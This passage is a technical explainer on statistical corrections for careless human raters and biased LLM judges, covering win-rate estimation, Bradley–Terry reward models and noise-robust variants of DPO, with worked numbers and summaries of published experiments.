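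Two of Arena's other safeguards, reweighting and the rank spread, do not correct for differences in voters' attention. In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before listing a model and claims that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often the site samples each model. Reweighting corrects for unequal numbers of votes, but it would leave A below B in the example above, because the problem there is the content of A's votes. The rank spread that Arena publishes, which is the range between the best and worst rank compatible with the confidence intervals, accounts only for chance variation in the votes.

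The choice of which votes to exclude can strongly affect the top of a leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* describes a fast way to find the votes on which a ranking depends most, and reports that removing 0.003% of votes can change the first-placed model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, because those votes are chosen for their effect on the ranking. But an ordinary filter removes thousands of times as many votes, and readers can't judge its effect unless the platform publishes the ranking with and without the filter.

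### Correcting an automated judge

Language models that act as judges need a similar correction, with one more unknown. A coin-flip rater is equally reliable whichever answer they prefer, but a judge may be good at recognising A's wins and poor at recognising B's. Write q_A for the probability that the judge picks A when people prefer A, and q_B for the matching probability for B. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives

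μ̂ = (judge's rate for A + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

If both accuracies are 85%, a judge that picks A 71% of the time implies a true rate of 80%, as in the running example. Unequal accuracies can favour one system, which is worse than pulling the rate towards 50%. Gao, Xu and colleagues measured accuracies of 78% and 53% for Gemini 1.0 Pro with one of their prompts in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024). A judge with those accuracies would give the first system a 63% win rate when the two systems are exactly tied.

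Gao and colleagues call their method Bayesian Win Rate Sampling. Suppose the judge picks A in 1,420 of 2,000 pairs, and people have labelled 200 of those pairs, preferring A in 160 and B in 40. The judge agrees with them on 136 of the 160 and 34 of the 40. The program draws plausible values for q_A from a Beta(137, 25) distribution, for q_B from Beta(35, 7), and for the rate at which the judge picks A from Beta(1421, 581), then puts all three into the formula. After 10,000 rounds for each judge, it pools the results, smooths them into a curve and reports the mean or the peak. The width of the curve shows the uncertainty in the estimate.

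In this example the results centre on 80% with a spread of about 4 points. The 200 human labels alone, if they are a random sample, would give 80% with a standard error of only 2.8 points, so the corrected judge gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, which requires a more accurate judge than this one. Their variance formula, which has a separate term for each accuracy, shows that running the judge on more pairs would hardly help here, because most of the error comes from the 200 human labels. PPI++, an alternative that Fiedler also tests, starts from the human average and uses the judge only to adjust it, by an amount chosen to reduce the variance.

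The savings are larger if an evaluator can measure a judge's accuracy once and reuse that measurement for other systems. Gao and colleagues tested this with human labels from a different pair of systems, comparing the average error of the mean estimate with that of the judges' raw rate.

| Dataset | Raw rate | Bayesian Win Rate Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 points | 12.9 points |
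| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 points | 6.4 points |
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 points | 11.2 points |

The correction helped on one dataset, made no difference on another and did harm on the third. When the human labels came from the systems being compared, labelling about 30% of the pairs was generally enough to improve on the raw win rate. Gao and colleagues explain that accuracies estimated on other systems fail because a judge's accuracy depends on which systems it is comparing. When one system is much better, the judge easily recognises its wins but tends to miss the cases where the weaker system did better.

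Fiedler shows that the failure can reverse a comparison. His judges marked single answers right or wrong, and he summarises each judge by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1. This is the annotator score that Raykar and Yu used, and it equals η for a coin-flip rater. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one of his comparisons, using one model's calibration for both produced a confident negative estimate of a positive difference. Dividing A's and B's leads by the same η̄ is the same mistake, and the error grows as J shrinks because it is also divided by J. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference between the two values with an interval. Sharing a calibration requires that this interval include zero, but that is not sufficient, because a small sample may have missed a real difference.

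### What an evaluation report should state

A report on human preferences should give the raw win rate beside the corrected one, so that readers can undo the correction if they don't trust it. It should describe the anchor by saying which test the raters took, how often attentive people pass it, and how the evaluator knows that pass rate. It should also say how many raters and labels the evaluator excluded, by what rule, and whether the evaluator fixed that rule before seeing the results, and it should show the results with nobody excluded. Uncertainty intervals should come from resampling raters. A leaderboard should report average attentiveness separately for each system, as Fiedler advises doing with J for judges.

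For the running example, with five gold questions per rater, all of this fits in a short paragraph:

> We collected 20 labels from each of 100 raters, who chose A in 71% of the 2,000 labels (95% interval 68% to 74%). Each rater also answered five gold questions, which supervised readers pass 98% of the time. Our raters passed 84%, which implies an average attentiveness of 0.70 and a corrected rate for A of 80% (76% to 84%). We computed both intervals by resampling raters and treating the 98% as exact. We excluded no raters.

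A reader who doubts the 98% can then redo the calculation. If supervised readers pass only 95% of the gold questions, average attentiveness is 0.75 and the corrected rate is 78%.

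## Training a model on labels from uneven raters

An evaluator can correct a win rate after collecting the labels because the rate summarises thousands of them. A developer training a model needs it to judge each pair of answers separately, but often has only one label per pair, and that label may be a random click.

A reward model computes a score for each answer from its text and the prompt. For each label, let m be the margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Training changes the model to reduce the total of

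loss = −log σ(m)

over all labels. This is the usual loss for the Bradley–Terry model. If the training data contain many similar pairs, the margin that minimises the loss is the log odds of the raw labels.

Under the coin-flip model, the raw rate can't exceed (1 + η)/2, so the fitted log odds can't exceed log((1 + η)/(1 − η)). At η = 0.7, this limit is 1.73. When raters differ, as in the running example, η is the average across raters.

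| True preference rate | True log odds | Log odds learned at η = 0.7 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.90 | 65% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.48 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.68 | 37% |

Strong preferences shrink the most, which changes how the reward model weighs one quality against another. Suppose 99% of attentive people prefer a safe drug dose to a dangerous one, and 60% prefer a friendly tone to a neutral one. The preference for safety is about 11 times as strong as the preference for tone in true log odds, but only 6 times as strong in the learned log odds.

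Under the temperature model, a constant level of attention only rescales the rewards, so it leaves these trade-offs alone.

Careless raters do more harm when they follow a habit that depends on the text than when they click at random. Suppose the 30 careless raters in the running example always click the longer answer, while the attentive raters split evenly on length. The longer answer then gets 65% of the labels, and the reward model learns to give it a bonus of 0.62. Xing points out that a default such as favouring familiar formats can fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that the raters were attentive. A habit of clicking left doesn't affect the rewards like this if the developer randomises the sides, because the model doesn't take an answer's position as an input.

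### The same shrinkage in DPO

DPO uses the same loss but calculates the margin from the language model's own probabilities:

m = k × [log(P(chosen)/P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))]

P is the probability the language model assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The constant k, which papers usually write as β, controls how far the model can move from its starting point.

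Cai and Li set k to 0.1. At that setting, to match a true preference rate of 80%, training must multiply the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's by about a million. To match the raw rate of 71%, it must multiply the ratio by only about 7,700, so rater carelessness leaves the trained model closer to where it started. The factors are this large because the probability of a long text is a product of hundreds of smaller probabilities, so modest changes to each can multiply into a large change overall.

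If every rater had a sensitivity of 0.7 in the temperature model, the developer could undo the shrinkage by lowering k to 0.07. Under the coin-flip model, no single k would undo it, because close pairs keep 70% of their log odds and lopsided pairs keep as little as 37%.

The ceiling applies when the model averages over many similar pairs, but a large model can also memorise individual labels. With one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether or not the rater read the answers. A model trained on careless labels can therefore understate clear preferences in general and still be overconfident on particular pairs that a rater labelled at random. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* makes a related criticism of DPO when several people judge each pair. Developers usually reduce the votes to a winner, so a 3–2 vote trains the model exactly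 as a 5–0 vote does.

### Dropping, weighting or changing the loss

A developer who has estimated each rater's η can drop the least attentive raters, give their labels less weight, or put η into the loss. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting the labels by multiplying each rater's loss by a reliability score. The score combines how consistent the rater is over time, when the wording changes, when the answers are reordered, and across related questions. The developer can average these measures or use the lowest, which gives little weight to a rater who is very inconsistent in any one way.

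The third option replaces σ(m) with the coin-flip model's probability for the label:

loss = −log[ησ(m) + (1 − η)/2]

Suppose 50 raters have η = 1, another 50 have η = 0.5, and all label the same number of pairs with a true preference rate of 80%.

| Method | Rate the model learns | Log odds | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.5% | 0.97 | All |
| Drop the second group | 80% | 1.39 | Half |
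| Weight each label by η | 75% | 1.10 | All |
| Put η into the loss | 80% | 1.39 | All |

Weighting recovers only part of the preference, because the labels that still carry weight include some random clicks. If all raters had the same η, weighting would multiply the whole loss by a constant and correct nothing. Dropping labels works perfectly in this example only because the first group reads everything.

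Changing the loss uses all the labels and recovers the right rate, but it requires knowing the raters' absolute level of attentiveness. Dropping raters requires only a ranking of them, and weighting them requires only their relative attentiveness. If the developer sets η to 0.6 when it is really 0.7, a model trained with the new loss learns a rate of 85% for a pair whose true rate is 80%. For pairs with a true rate above 93%, the raw rate is higher than 80%, the maximum possible for a rater with η = 0.6. No finite margin fits those pairs, so their margins keep growing until something else in the training stops them.

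### Labels that contradict the model

Training changes the model in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines how hard each label pulls on the margin. Under the ordinary loss, the pull is 1 − σ(m). The new loss multiplies this by BBQ's weight γ, the probability that the label was a real judgement, calculated with p = σ(m). For a rater with η = 0.6, the pulls are:

| Margin for the chosen answer | Ordinary loss | Weighted by η | η in the loss | Share of ordinary pull kept by the new loss |
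|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 12% |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 45% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 74% |

A negative margin means the rater chose the answer the model scores lower. Under the ordinary loss, such a label influences training more as the margin becomes more negative. Under the new loss, its influence peaks at a margin of about −0.7 and weakens as the margin falls further, because a strong disagreement with the model looks more like a random click.

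Discounting labels that contradict a confident reward model is sensible if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the loss also discounts the labels that could correct it. Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores a confident false answer 3 points above a true one, and attentive raters choose the true one 80% of the time. With attentiveness set to η = 0.6, the labels still move the model in the right direction on average, but only about one-ninth as strongly as under the ordinary loss.

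Re-estimating η from the same margins can make this worse. A rater who often spots the false answers will disagree with the model and so appear careless. If the rater's estimated η falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a label with a margin of −3 has only 4% of its usual influence on the model.

A developer can reduce the problem by training with the ordinary loss first and switching to the new loss once the model has learned from the contradictory labels at full weight. DPO starts with every margin at zero, so the new loss initially acts like weighting by η and discounts contradictory labels only as the margins grow. The developer should also estimate η on pairs outside the training data, because a model that has memorised its training labels gives them all positive margins, which makes every rater look attentive.

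*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several studies that use the temperature model, which gives each annotator a reliability parameter β and changes the loss to −log σ(βm). With β = 0.6, a label with a margin of −3 keeps 54% of its usual gradient, and one with a margin of 3 gets 180%. This loss is safer when raters read everything but miss subtle differences, because labels that strongly contradict the model keep more of their influence. It is less suitable for raters who answer at random, since their labels contradict the model by chance.

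### How much noise training can tolerate

Researchers had measured the effect of bad labels before anyone applied the coin-flip model to language-model training. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. They took correct labels from a larger reward model, corrupted a chosen share of them, and measured how often that reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's.

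In one version, they flipped labels at random. Careless clicks produce the same pattern, since a rater with attentiveness η gives the wrong label with probability (1 − η)/2 when there is a definite right answer. A noise rate of 15% therefore corresponds to an average η of 0.7, and 40% to 0.2.

At noise rates below 30% (η above 0.4), adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, but training on completely random labels made it worse. Two other kinds of noise, one concentrated on close pairs and one that imitated an inaccurate reward model, were similarly harmful at the same noise rate.

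Stronger regularisation (a larger k or more dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training) didn't help and sometimes hurt. Filtering out the pairs with the smallest score gaps helped against the other two kinds of noise, even when it removed more than half of the data. It did nothing against random flips, which are equally common on close and lopsided pairs. But random clicks may still be concentrated in particular people. In the running example, 15% of all labels are wrong clicks, all from the 30 coin tossers, so filtering raters can remove noise that filtering pairs can't.

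The filtering results are a best case because Gao and colleagues measured the score gaps with the same reward model that supplied the correct labels. They also cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on the MT-Bench dataset were noisy. Two attentive raters judging a pair with p = 0.8 disagree 32% of the time, so honest disagreement, rather than carelessness, could account for much of that noise.

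#### Robust versions of DPO

Another approach changes the loss without using rater identities. The developer assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being wrong. Label smoothing, a common heuristic, then gives the chosen answer a weight of 1 − ε in the loss and the rejected answer a weight of ε. This discourages extreme margins, but it moves the learned preference further towards 50%. In the running example, ε is 0.15, and smoothing turns the raw 71% into 65%.

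*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) developed a loss, rDPO, that corrects for the flips instead:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The expected rDPO loss equals the DPO loss with clean labels, so with ε = 0.15 the learned rate returns to 80%. rDPO makes the same correction on average as the coin-flip loss, but it increases the influence of contradictory labels instead of reducing it. With η = 0.6, which means ε = 0.2, a label with a margin of −3 has 135% of its usual influence under rDPO and 12% under the coin-flip loss. Random clicks also keep their influence under rDPO, which makes training noisier.

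The paper proved bounds on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. In its tests, rDPO did significantly better than both ordinary DPO and DPO with label smoothing, including in a test that used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with GPT-4 as the judge. A single ε does not account for differences between raters. An analyst who knows each rater's η could give each one a separate ε, but would need the same anchor as for the coin-flip loss.

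### Filtering 400 simulated users

Cai and Li tested whether estimated attentiveness can improve DPO. They simulated 400 users with up to 50 labels each, for a total of about 20,000. A reward model with 27 billion parameters made the attentive choices, and coin tosses decided the rest. After fitting the attentiveness model by EM, they kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive.

The experiments used two distributions of attentiveness, η. In the first, 80% of users had η = 0.98 and the other 20% had η = 0.2. In the second, η followed a Beta(6, 2) distribution, whose mean is 0.75. The prompts came from the public datasets UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3. The win rates below compare each trained model with its starting version.

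| Model trained | Prompts | Distribution of η | All users | Top 80% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | Two groups | 63% | 67% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | Beta | 58% | 64% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer3 | Two groups | 67% | 73% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer3 | Beta | 67% | 68% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Two groups | 52% | 56% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Beta | 51% | 52% | 1 |
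| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | Two groups | 58% | 66% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | Beta | 56% | 60% | 4 |

Filtering helped in all eight comparisons, by 4 points on average, even though it removed a fifth of the users. The size of each gain is less certain because the results have no standard errors. A perfect filter would cut the share of wrong labels by about 8 points in the two-group case and by less than 3 points in the Beta case. Yet on UltraFeedback, Qwen gained more in the Beta case. Its 6-point gain there is also larger, relative to the drop in wrong labels, than any Gao and colleagues found at low noise rates, so chance probably contributed.

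Keeping 80% of users worked best for the Beta(6, 2) users, while a stricter filter did better when more users were careless. A developer with real users wouldn't know the true distribution of attentiveness and would have to choose the cutoff by training models with several cutoffs and testing them, preferably against human judgements.

#### The gap between the two answering models

Cai and Li also varied the models that wrote the answers. They found a gain of 6 points at μ = 0.98, compared with the gains of 4 points at μ = 0.74 and zero at μ = 0.5 described earlier. The win rate rose to 64% at both μ = 0.98 and μ = 0.74.

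In the experiment at μ = 0.98, labels from users with an average η of 0.75 match the reward model's choice 87.5% of the time, and a perfect filter that kept the top 80% would raise this to about 90%. A developer who ignored the users and always marked the stronger model's answer as better would match the reward model's choice 98% of the time. The result at μ = 0.74 is therefore a better guide to the filter's value, because the users there add information that the developer doesn't already have. The main Qwen experiments in the table also used the pair of answering models with μ = 0.98.

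#### One reward model in two roles

According to the appendix, the same reward model supplied the attentive users' labels and scored the trained models. A win rate of 67% means the reward model scored the trained model's answer higher on 67% of the test prompts. The experiment therefore shows that training a language model on cleaner copies of a reward model's preferences brings it closer to those preferences. If the reward model overrates long answers, a language model that learned to write them would win more often.

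Two standard tests, MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reward model, though neither measures whether people like the answers. Filtering raised Qwen's MMLU score by 0.4 to 1.2 points and its GSM8K score by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Llama's MMLU score fell in two of the four comparisons, and its GSM8K score fell in one.

The simulation also leaves out the hardest problems with real users. The simulated attentive users all had identical tastes, so a user who disagreed with the others had always clicked at random. Users' attention didn't depend on the length of the answers, and no user had a habit such as choosing the longer one. Cai and Li suggest letting attention vary with the prompt and answers, which would allow a developer to remove individual labels instead of whole users.

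### Tests with real raters

Testing rater models on real labels requires data that identify the rater, and most methods also need several labels per pair. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* notes that very few public datasets have several labels per pair. It tests its method, RGPO, on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs judged by 227 identified annotators.

RGPO trains on the estimated true preferences described earlier instead of using the coin-flip model, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The researchers added it to DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and trained two language models with each. They compared the results with those from training on ordinary combined votes, using two benchmarks judged by a language model.

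RGPO improved 16 of the 18 scores on MultiPref, and 7 of the improvements were statistically significant. The median change was a gain of 1.2 points. The biggest, from 69% to 85%, came from SimPO with Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers took RGPO apart, using DPO with a Llama 3 model, the re-estimated preferences accounted for most of the improvement:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | Arena-Hard |
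|---|---|---|
| DPO on combined votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Dropping pairs with low stated confidence | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Re-estimated preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

These results don't isolate the value of knowing who gave each label. Re-estimating the preferences raised the share of ties, which RGPO drops, from 12% to 29%, so the model also trained on fewer ambiguous pairs. The comparison with low-confidence pairs only partly addresses this, because it relies on annotators' self-reported confidence. A better control would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the closest votes, without using annotator identities.

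The low reliability scores are also weak evidence of carelessness. Most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and those below 0.4 had generally labelled very few pairs. An annotator with unusual tastes would score low too.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities. The researchers instead used each label's position in a pair's list of annotations, so one "annotator" could be several people. RGPO raised most scores there too. With SimPO and Llama 3, it raised the unadjusted AlpacaEval score from 12% to 26%, but the model had scored 32% before any of this training, so RGPO reduced the damage from training but the score still fell overall.

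Another approach models the disagreement between raters instead of resolving it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a reward model to predict both an average reward and a variance for each answer. Preference labels alone can't determine both, so the method adds two rough labels per answer that record whether its quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. It outperformed the other methods in tests on MultiPref and three other datasets. But the predicted variance may reflect careless rating as well as differences in taste.

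Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator who preferred short sentences and another who preferred long ones, then trained a language model on their pooled choices as if they came from one person. The model produced many medium-length sentences, which neither annotator favoured. In a simpler simulation, the researchers separated two annotators' preferences without knowing who gave each label, but the same approach failed with the language model.

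No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with the coin-flip loss on labels from real, identified raters. Researchers could run a first test on MultiPref by estimating η on one part of the data, training on another part with each of the three remedies, and asking supervised readers to compare the resulting models. A control that removes the same number of labels at random would show whether any gain from filtering comes from choosing the right raters.
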